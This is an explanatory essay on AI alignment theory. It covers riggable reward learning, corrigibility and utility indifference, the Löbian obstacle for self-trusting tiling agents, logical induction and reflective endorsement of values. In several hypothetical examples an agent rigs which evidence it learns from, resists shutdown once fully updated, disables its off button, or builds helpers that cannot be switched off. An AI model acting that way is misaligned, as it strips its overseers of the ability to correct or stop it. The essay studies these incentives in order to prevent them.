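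The designers must also put the candidates on a common scale. If they give two marks per plate instead of one, committing to plates is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80, and committing to cups is still worth 60. Without a lesson, the robot will make plates even though cups are more likely to be right.

Adding a constant doesn't change the robot's choices as long as the robot can't influence whether plates are right. If every outcome gets 50 extra marks when plates are right, each option gains the same 0.4 × 50 = 20 marks. But if the robot could influence whether plates are right, it would have a reason to make them right in order to collect the extra marks.

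### Choosing whom to ask

The designers still have to say what counts as evidence, and the robot can influence that evidence because its actions produce some of it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. Success is easier in banking, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1.

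Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It will ask its mother, because her answer leads to the higher reward. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent can push the expected result toward a function that is easier to satisfy. The child maximises the same kind of sum as the learning robot, with each function's probability multiplied by its score, so maximising that sum doesn't guarantee honest learning.

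If both parents are certain to agree, the child can't affect the answer by choosing whom to ask. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, meaning facts about the world determine the right function and the child's actions can only reveal it. The lesson about cups and plates was also uninfluenceable.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other would say. The child can't raise the probability of "banker" in advance by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the answer still depends on whom the child asks.

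An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Normally it gets a reward of 1 for winning with whichever colour it plays. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will get 1 when its opponent wins. Each function still has a 50% chance of being the one the program gets, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps them.

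A riggable process can even make an agent choose an option that is worse under every function it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child 1 mark under both career functions, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 marks and asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking the father would have avoided that loss, whichever career is right.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid with the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope in different squares. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent could predict this from its training. But its learning rule gives the banker's and doctor's functions equal weight until it asks a parent. The agent therefore avoids both parents and takes the money, which it scores at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 =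 4.9. The doctor's function scores this outcome at −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walks to the mother and back before it takes the money, and ends up with 9.5. It could have had 9.9 by going straight to the money, but it gives full weight to the banker's function only after it has heard her answer.

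The proposed repair defines the right function by what would have happened under some fixed policy, whatever the agent really does. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour. The agent could write one itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that someone *would have written* if we had never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own. In the grid, the repaired agents take the mother's answer as correct whether or not they ask her, and they avoid both the pointless walk and the refusal to ask.

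The repair requires designers to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance, and it restricts later corrections. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to be able to change the process later must therefore accept some risk that the agent will influence the changes.

### When the robot has learned enough

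Even a robot that learns honestly will stop asking once it is confident enough. Suppose the lesson now takes a day, so the robot can make only 90 objects afterwards. Let p be the probability of the more likely candidate. Asking is worth 90 and going ahead is worth 100p, so the robot asks as long as p is below 0.9. At p = 0.6, it asks. If other evidence has already raised p to 0.99, going ahead is worth 99, so it doesn't ask.

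This is sensible if the rule is right, but it undermines the popular hope that an uncertain agent will let people switch it off if it knows they understand its true goal better than it does. Suppose the robot still assigns a probability of 0.6 to cups being the right goal, and its owner knows the right answer. If the robot shuts down, the owner will make 70 of the right thing by hand. Shutting down is then worth 70 and carrying on with cups is worth 60, so the robot should shut down.

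But the robot may be able to keep itself switched on, spend a day learning from the owner, and then make 90 of the right thing. This beats both alternatives, so the robot resists the shutdown. AI safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned everything it can about its goal from people, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to them. If the agent can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off even while it is still learning.

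The robot has a reason to defer to its owner only if it expects the owner to choose better than it would. That requires the owner's choices to depend on which utility function is right, in which case the robot can learn about the function from them. If a designer tried to limit this learning by making the owner's behaviour uninformative about the right function, the robot would lose its reason to defer.

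Defenders of uncertain agents question whether this is a problem. If the right function was among the candidates and the robot has learned it correctly, the owner loses by switching it off. If the owner would use the shutdown to improve the robot, a repair that took half a day would leave time for 95 objects, more than the 90 from learning first. On this view, the main danger is a badly chosen set of candidates or a bad rule for using evidence.

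That danger is also the main reason to want an off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an agent whose task is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. Instead, the agent tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging them. It is unsure what satisfies people, but has no doubt that it should maximise their satisfaction.

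In the same way, the learning robot is uncertain whether cups or plates are right, but not about the rule that relates them to the evidence. It will use that rule to judge any proposal to replace it, just as a realistic agent uses its present utility function to judge a new one. The designers could add a higher rule that treats several lower rules as candidates. The robot could then doubt each lower rule, but the higher one would be fixed, and the robot would have the same reason to protect it.

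### Making an agent indifferent to its switch

A designer could instead use a preference framework that switches utility functions when someone presses a button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. A capable AI could take control of the explosives or the guard. It would have less reason to do this if it didn't care whether the guard pressed the button.

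Soares and colleagues study a simple version with a normal function, U_N, and a shutdown function, U_S. The agent acts, finds out whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. It uses U_N if the button is unpressed and U_S if it is pressed. Suppose for the cup robot, U_N gives 100 marks for a full run of cups, U_S gives 1 mark for halting, and there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the button. The robot's expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5. It would give up 20 cups to disable the button, since that would leave it with 80. If halting scored 1,000 instead, the robot would have an incentive to get the owner to press the button, and might do something alarming to achieve this.

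To remove both incentives, Soares and colleagues add an adjustment to the shutdown score. For each first action a, it is

f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

where E is the expected score in each case. For the cup robot, f is 100 − 1 = 99, so it gets 100 marks whether it runs normally or halts. It still halts when the owner presses the button, because the adjustment adds the same amount to everything it might do afterwards. And it won't give up a single cup to make the button more or less likely to be pressed.

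However, the adjustment also removes the robot's reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose it can build a helper with an off switch and make 99 cups, or save effort by leaving out the switch and make 100. If the owner presses the button while a helper without a switch is running, U_S assigns that outcome a value of −1,000.

| First action | Normal score if unpressed | Shutdown score if pressed | Adjustment | Total if pressed |
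|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a helper with an off switch | 99 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Build a helper without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The robot builds the helper that can't be shut down, because the adjustment cancels the loss from the disaster but still counts the gain from the extra cup. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in normal operation and however large the loss in a shutdown. The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code, so it will keep its shutdown behaviour only if it loses nothing in normal operation by doing so.

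Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this as one of two ways the scheme fails to stay stable over time. The other arises if the agent keeps recalculating the adjustment but judges the future by today's value. Suppose the robot begins with an adjustment of 99 and might later lose half its clay, leaving enough for only 50 cups. By the original adjustment, a shutdown would then still score 100, so the robot would want its later self to get the button pressed. Its later self would use a new adjustment of 49 and be indifferent. The earlier robot therefore has a reason to prevent the recalculation. If the designers build the recalculation into the utility function from the start, this conflict disappears, but the robot goes back to building unstoppable helpers.

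The adjusted agent also has an odd incentive to arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues give an example in which U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so U_N is 10 in the unpressed case. The adjustment raises the score in the pressed case to match, so the agent expects 10 overall. It therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

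Soares and colleagues suggest that designers might remove this incentive by making the agent consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than what is probable given that nobody did. They think the problem with the helper is harder, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. They also leave open how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. An agent that will give up nothing builds the unstoppable helper, but one that will give up anything may waste resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

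## Can an agent trust its own reasoning and that of its successors?

Suppose the cup robot can build a replacement with the same utility function, which values only cups. The replacement believes that clay hardens best in a cold kiln, so every cup it makes falls apart. The first robot would score this replacement at 0, even though their functions match. An agent therefore has to judge both what a successor will want and how well it will reason.

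Working out what the successor would do in every situation, to check whether the first robot approves, often defeats the purpose of having a successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that a successor or a tool has to be more capable than its maker to be worth making. A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program could play those moves itself. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, discusses what it calls the Vingean Principle, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Under this principle, a theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do and has to rely on more abstract knowledge of what the successor is like.

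The difficulty doesn't depend on building anything. An agent that puts off a question until tomorrow is relying on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Formal proof is the strictest kind of reasoning, and much of the early work was about agents that act only on proofs. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a rule, and a computer can check every step.

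Because we can encode sentences and proofs as numbers, a system that covers ordinary arithmetic can also express claims about its own proofs. Let T be such a system, with axioms that a computer can list. We write T ⊢ φ when there is a proof of the sentence φ in T, and □φ for the sentence "T proves φ". Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The system is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥. According to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

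if T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be a reason to suspect that it is inconsistent.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Suppose we want T to support the claim that it is reliable about some sentence φ, so that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Löb's theorem allows this only if T already proves φ:

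if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

Let φ be "the kiln is cold", and suppose T includes some facts about the robot's workshop. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the seemingly harmless conditional "if T proves the kiln is cold, then the kiln is cold", it also proves that the kiln is cold, whether or not it is. The same holds for "the kiln is hot", so if T proved such a conditional for every sentence, it would prove that the kiln is both hot and cold.

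The proof uses the trick that lets a program refer to its own text. We construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves Ψ, then φ". We also need three facts about □, known as the Löb conditions:

- if T proves A, then T proves □A;
- T proves □A → □□A;
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).

The argument then runs as follows, with every line provable in T:

1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ), by construction.
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ), because a proof of Ψ gives a proof of its equivalent.
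3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ), by the last condition.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by the middle condition.
5. □Ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, which is what we assumed.
7. □Ψ → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. Ψ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □Ψ, because we have just proved Ψ.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's theorem follows if we let φ be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write "T doesn't prove a contradiction", so if T proves it, T also proves ⊥.

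These ten lines don't require □ to mean "provable". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same reasoning to knowledge and belief. KD45, a standard logic of belief, meets the Löb conditions and has the axiom B⊥ → ⊥, where Bφ means "the agent believes φ". This axiom says that an agent never believes a contradiction. If the language contains sentences like Ψ, we can use Löb's theorem to derive ⊥ from the axiom. The usual logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, also become inconsistent, because they assume that whatever an agent knows is true.

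The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reflect on themselves, and it offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem. The standard logics become inconsistent only when self-referring sentences are added, but an agent that can reason about its own code can probably express such sentences.

### The Löbian obstacle

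*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They studied agents "whose decision systems will approve the construction of highly similar agents", and called them tiling agents because each generation repeats the pattern of the last, like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to their most straightforward design for such an agent.

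To see why, let G be "at least 100 cups get made". The cup robot takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. It is considering a faster successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. It would like to argue like this:

- The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b leads to G.
- If T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G.
- So whatever the successor does will lead to G.

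The robot can establish the first claim by reading the successor's code. The middle claim is where it has to trust T, and in symbols it is

□(b → G) → (b → G)

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves will lead to G. If the robot knew which action the successor would take, it could look for a proof that the action leads to G. But the successor is worth building because it will find proofs that the robot hasn't found. To approve it in advance, the robot needs the middle claim for every action the successor might consider, including smashing every cup. If T proved the claim for smashing, it would also prove that smashing every cup leads to 100 cups, and both robots would then be allowed to smash them.

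So a robot with consistent axioms can't use this argument to approve a faster copy of itself, even if nothing is wrong with the copy. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. A successor with extra axioms is no easier to approve, because it can prove everything T proves, so trusting all its proofs would mean trusting all of T's. The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, meets the same obstacle if the new program also acts on proofs.

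People seem to be better at trusting their own reasoning. A mathematician who works in T usually believes that its theorems are true, although she can't prove this within T. We could give the robot the same belief as an extra axiom, but it would then be reasoning in a larger system, with no proof that this system is reliable.

### Weaker successors and supervised ones

The robot can approve a successor whose system is weaker than its own. We start with a basic system T₀ and build a series of stronger ones, each of which adds the claim that the one before it is reliable:

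T₁ = T₀ plus "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", for every sentence φ
T₂ = T₁ plus "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", for every sentence φ

and so on. None of these systems vouches for itself, so Löb's theorem does no damage. A robot that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last robot can't approve even a copy of itself.

The designer therefore has to set the number of generations at the start. A robot that begins with T₁₀₀ and replaces itself once a year will run out of theories after a century. The robot wanted to build a better reasoner, but each successor has fewer axioms than its maker and can prove less, even if it is faster and has better sensors.

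*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. Each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next with a proof, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. Even so, according to the paper, giving another agent general permission to act is much harder to justify than accepting its judgement about a particular action.

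The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act. Suppose the faster robot finds a plan and hands over a proof that the plan works. The first robot can check the proof and carry out the plan without having to believe that the faster robot is reliable in general. For a machine that rewrites itself, the restriction could be that it may change only certain parts of its code. However, the first robot must approve each action, so it can never fully hand over control to a better agent.

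### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is reliable. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that a conclusion can be less probable than the claims it follows from. If A and A → B each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of B can be as low as 0.8. The third Löb condition has no such loss, because a proof of A and a proof of A → B always give a proof of B.

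Self-reference still leads to a contradiction if an agent can know its own probabilities exactly. Let P be its probabilities, and let λ be the sentence "P(λ) is below 0.5". An agent that knows P(λ) should give λ a probability of 1 if P(λ) is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No value of P(λ) satisfies this rule, which is the same rule that left one of the self-referring utility functions without a solution.

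Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a way out in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They require the agent to know its probabilities to any precision short of exactness. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Now P(λ) can be 0.5. The agent is certain that P(λ) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and even between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it can't tell whether P(λ) is below 0.5. That claim is λ itself, so the agent gives it a probability of 0.5.

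Christiano and his co-authors proved that some probabilities meet this requirement and also respect all the laws of logic, but no program can compute them. If one could, we could write a second program that estimates the probability of "this program outputs 1", then outputs 1 if the estimate is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Since that program always finishes, we can prove what it outputs using simple arithmetic, so the probability must be 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0. This is a contradiction, because the program outputs 1 only when the estimate is below 0.5 and 0 only when it is at least 0.5.

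### An oracle that may toss a coin

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano applied a similar idea to programs that reason about one another. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with a probability above p?" The programs may toss coins, and they may consult the oracle themselves. If O(M, p) is the oracle's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

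if P(M outputs 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1
if P(M outputs 0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0

When neither condition holds, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. The only consistent value of q is 0.5. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

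An agent with such an oracle can reason about agents as powerful as itself, including its own successors, because their programs can consult the same oracle. It doesn't need a hierarchy in which each reasoner understands only weaker ones. But no computer can fully implement the oracle. If a program could compute the probability of each of the oracle's answers, another program could compute the oracle's answer about itself and then do the opposite without randomizing. The oracle also avoids the question the Vingean Principle raises, because the agent can use it to find how likely its successor is to make each choice and so can predict its successor instead of trusting it.

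### A market that learns to trust its later prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer can run, although its beliefs become reliable only over time. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n, P_n(φ), is the probability the algorithm gives φ that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from them.

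Trust in later beliefs is one of the many consequences of this condition. Suppose a share costs 30 cents today and its price next month will foreseeably be 60 cents. A trader could buy now, sell next month, and keep repeating this with shares in other sentences. If the market leaves no such opportunity, today's prices must already reflect whatever anyone can efficiently foresee about later prices.

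We might try to express this trust with the condition

P_n(φ | P_m(φ) > p) ≥ p

where m is a later day and the bar means "given that". Told that it will later give φ a probability above p, the inductor should give φ a probability of at least p now. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, logical inductors don't satisfy the exact condition, and we shouldn't want them to. Let φ be "on day m, the price of this sentence is below 0.5". If the inductor learns that the price will be above 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false and give it a probability of 0.

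The version that Garrabrant and colleagues prove blurs the information slightly. Let s be a number that is 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises steadily in between, where δ is a small positive number. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and let E_n be the inductor's expected value on day n. Then

E_n[1(φ) · s] ≳ p · E_n[s]

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to nothing as n grows. The self-referring sentence no longer causes trouble, because its later price will be very close to 0.5. If δ is 0.01 and the price is 0.5001, s is only 0.01, so both sides are close to 0.

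A logical inductor also comes to trust the system whose theorems it observes. For any computable function f, however fast it grows,

P_n("T has no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1

provided that T is consistent. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the inductor becomes confident without a proof. It never becomes certain that T has no contradiction of any length, and the probability of that claim settles somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. For an agent that will only ever read finite proofs, confidence about finite lengths may be enough.

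Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for consistent systems stronger than T. An inductor that observes only the theorems of ordinary arithmetic can learn to trust much stronger axioms for set theory, whereas each robot in the chain could approve only a weaker system. A logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems in good time, even if their shortest contradictions are very long. An algorithm that trusted every system until it found a contradiction would also trust the consistent ones, but it would keep trusting an inconsistent one until it found the contradiction.

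The algorithm's prices on a given day are allowed to be wrong, so the argument that showed the earlier probabilities to be uncomputable doesn't apply to it. It is still far from practical. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently, may take extremely long to show its good properties, and doesn't make decisions. Its self-trust also covers only what the same algorithm will believe after more thought. A robot with this kind of self-trust has no guarantee about a successor with different code, or about what its own later self will do with its beliefs.

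### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski has worked on closing the gap between an agent's trust in its later beliefs and its trust in its later actions. In his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, he treats self-trust as the main bottleneck in preventing harmful self-modifications. Consistent with this view, Demski and colleagues later defined one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. This trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, and the two agents may be the same machine at different times.

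Some ordinary agents don't trust themselves in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that always acts on its latest information would refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to modify itself so that it would pay.

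*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for self-modification. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face, so it pays. Likewise, the hitchhiker could choose to be someone who pays the driver, without needing a pill.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy π at once:

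π* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π)

where u is its utility. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided that the environment is fair. Fairness means that utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. The proof is short. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it, and fairness gives the two policies the same expected utility. The villain with a brain scanner, who demands a new utility function, breaks this assumption.

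Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that settles every future choice in advance has no later decision left to trust. They therefore turn to an earlier version of the theory, in which the agent works out one action at a time. For an observation o,

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a)

This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button, then forget which it pressed and press again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although it could gain from a modification that forced it to press green both times.

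A theorem for this kind of agent has to exclude such traps. The easiest way is to assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Given this assumption and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the result depends almost entirely on this assumption, which Demski and colleagues call bold and unjustifiable.

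They then prove a version in which the agent reasons about its own way of deciding. It rests on five assumptions:

- each modification fixes exactly one other choice, and can't force further modifications;
- forcing a choice has the same expected utility as pretending to force it and then making that choice anyway;
- the agent knows that it will decide by the rule above, though not which action the rule will select;
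- the agent expects its best response to one observation to remain best when it also takes its response to the other into account;
- the expected utility of letting its later self choose the best action is at least as high as that of the best action it could name now.

Suppose the robot considers forcing its later self to use the small kiln. By the fairness assumption, this is worth no more than finding that its later self uses the small kiln anyway. That in turn is worth no more than having its later self make the best available choice. The robot expects its later self to do at least this well by following the rule, and it knows that its later self will follow it. The modification therefore gains nothing:

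E(u | modify) ≤ the highest E(u | a) among actions a that modify nothing

This result fits the Vingean Principle better, because the agent doesn't have to know what it will do later. The last assumption still comes close to breaking the principle. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present all their results as mathematical sketches.

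The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to modify itself. The agent could still remove an off switch that makes no difference to its expected utility. The theorem's assumptions also don't restrict what u measures, so passing this test shows only that the agent's rule for choosing actions suits the goal it already has.

### Trust without perfect knowledge

A realistic agent will sometimes misjudge how well its later self will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to allow for this by tracking the error through its proof. The error does not grow along the way, so if the agent misjudges its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification to the best alternative by at most ε. The write-up treats errors in the other steps the same way, and argues that for an agent that keeps learning, the average error over time goes to zero.

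The main version of that claim assumes that the probability of each later action doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. According to the write-up, we can avoid this assumption by accepting a weaker guarantee or by requiring the agent to keep exploring. Until others have checked the proofs, we should treat the result as a proposal.

An average error that goes to zero is also weak protection against permanent changes. An agent that makes a mistake worth 1 mark on days 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 has an average error of 0.004 after 1,000 days, and the average keeps falling if the pattern continues. Yet a single mistake could do lasting harm if it leads the agent to rewrite itself irreversibly. Demski and colleagues argue that an agent also can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come. They expect even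 the most realistic theorems to need some limit on self-modification.

Logical induction seems a natural source of beliefs for such an agent, but it doesn't fit updateless decision theory well. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". One difficulty is that an updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for commitments. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it has learned since, unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet know how to guarantee this.

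Another difficulty is that sentences describing the agent's possible states of mind can be too long for a logical inductor to assign them probabilities, which the agent needs in order to plan for those states. On any day, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed an extension that covers these longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this extension, with some further conditions, would support a better tiling theorem.

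The same tools could apply when the two reasoners have little in common. The *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a research training programme, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other represents the progress of AI. If the AI's forecasts prove more accurate than ours, we may have good reason to adopt them, but whether to let the AI act on them is a separate decision. An AI that wants plates and predicts kilns perfectly will be very good at making plates. If we want cups, its accuracy is a reason to believe its forecasts, but it also makes putting the AI in charge of the workshop worse for us.

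## Does passing its own test justify a set of values?

A robot that values cups can examine its goal, find nothing wrong with it and decide to keep it, and so can a robot that values plates. People also examine their values, and philosophers have often thought that a value is better justified if we still approve of it afterwards. If our approval helps justify our values, we need to explain why the robots' approval wouldn't justify theirs just as much.

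### Approval on reflection

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that our moral sense gains force when we examine it and approve of where it comes from. In his account, we approve of kindness largely because we sympathise with the people it helps. When we learn this about ourselves, we approve of the sympathy too. But a man who discovers that his contempt for a colleague comes from envy may be unable to approve of the envy, and his contempt may then weaken.

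The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a larger role. We can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, and in her view the desire gives us a reason only if we can endorse acting on it. She thinks our endorsement creates the reason's authority rather than just being evidence of it. But she doesn't think every outlook that approves of itself is acceptable. She argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, as the source of that value, and so must value humanity in others.

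The cup robot looks like a counterexample, since its utility function assigns no value to robots or people. A follower of Korsgaard could answer that the robot doesn't value cups in her sense, because it never asks whether it has reason to make them. But we could build a robot that asks this question and answers it by counting cups.

John Rawls described a method for reflecting on many judgements at once. We start with judgements about particular cases, made calmly and with nothing to gain. We look for general principles that would explain them, then adjust the principles or the judgements until the two agree. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

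The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of three claims that seem plausible separately but can't all be true:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

Anyone who wants a consistent view has to give up at least one of them. If there is an ethical truth that doesn't depend on what we think, our judgements may be imperfect evidence of it, and looking for principles is like fitting a curve to noisy measurements. Carlsmith asks why someone who doubts that there is such a truth should bother looking for principles. She could follow her intuition in each case, and keep both the suit and her disapproval of people who let children drown.

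He considers two common answers and finds neither fully adequate. One is that some people simply prefer consistent values, but this makes consistency one preference among many, so a person who cared more about suits could leave the conflict alone. The other is that inconsistent people can lose money through a series of trades, as the stamp collector did. He also notes that a slaveholder could have defended his way of life by saying he was following his intuitions. This is an uncomfortable precedent, though it counts against the policy only if we can explain what was wrong with the slaveholder's intuitions.

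### Choices that survive argument

*Rational choice* defends a limited form of consistency without assuming any ethical truth. On this account, someone's choices are rational if nobody could argue her out of them by her own standards. The relevant argument would show her a series of decisions in which her choices defeat her own aims.

Let T be a series of decisions and T* the set of all outcomes it could lead to. Let C(T*) be the outcomes she would accept if she could pick directly from that set, and C*(T) the outcomes her own choices could bring about. Her choices are rational if, for every such series,

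C*(T) ⊆ C(T*)

In words, she never ends up with something she would have turned down at the start.

Suppose a woman always takes the larger of two amounts of wine, but would choose one glass if she could pick any amount. At a party, the host offers her a glass, and will offer a second if she accepts. She will end up with no glasses or two, although only her own choices prevent her from having one. She can see the problem without adopting anyone else's values. If she thinks ahead, she will want the host to limit her to one glass.

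The definition is more permissive than it looks. Take the stamp collector again, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose that when all three are available, she would accept only A. If one shop sells A and C while another sells B and C, she will buy C in the first and B in the second, so she can't get A. If she would instead accept either A or B from the full set, she can go to the second shop and buy B. Her preferences still form a circle, but no series of decisions forces her to accept something she would have refused at the start.

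Some strange goals also pass. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain. *Rational choice* replies that someone can have no reason for a preference without having a reason to change it. The man can pass as long as his choices don't frustrate his own aims, which makes him hard to argue with, but he will still be in agony on Tuesday.

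### A forecast that recommends itself

We can check many beliefs against the world, so they offer a clearer view of what self-approval can and can't establish. Suppose Vera is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow. She must report a number r between 0 and 1, and her penalty depends on the distance between r and the truth, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is the square of that distance, she expects to pay

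0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

The expected penalty is lowest when r is 0.7. It is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1, so judged by her own *credence*, or degree of belief, her best report is that credence.

If the penalty is the distance itself, she expects to pay

0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r = 0.7 − 0.4r

The expected penalty is now 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and still 0.30 for reporting 1. If Vera wants the credence with the lowest expected penalty, as calculated from her present credence, she should become certain of rain, although she has learned nothing new about the weather.

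This failure shows that her credence conflicts with her standard of accuracy, but it doesn't show which of the two is at fault. Most of us would blame the standard, because it rewards a forecaster for exaggerating.

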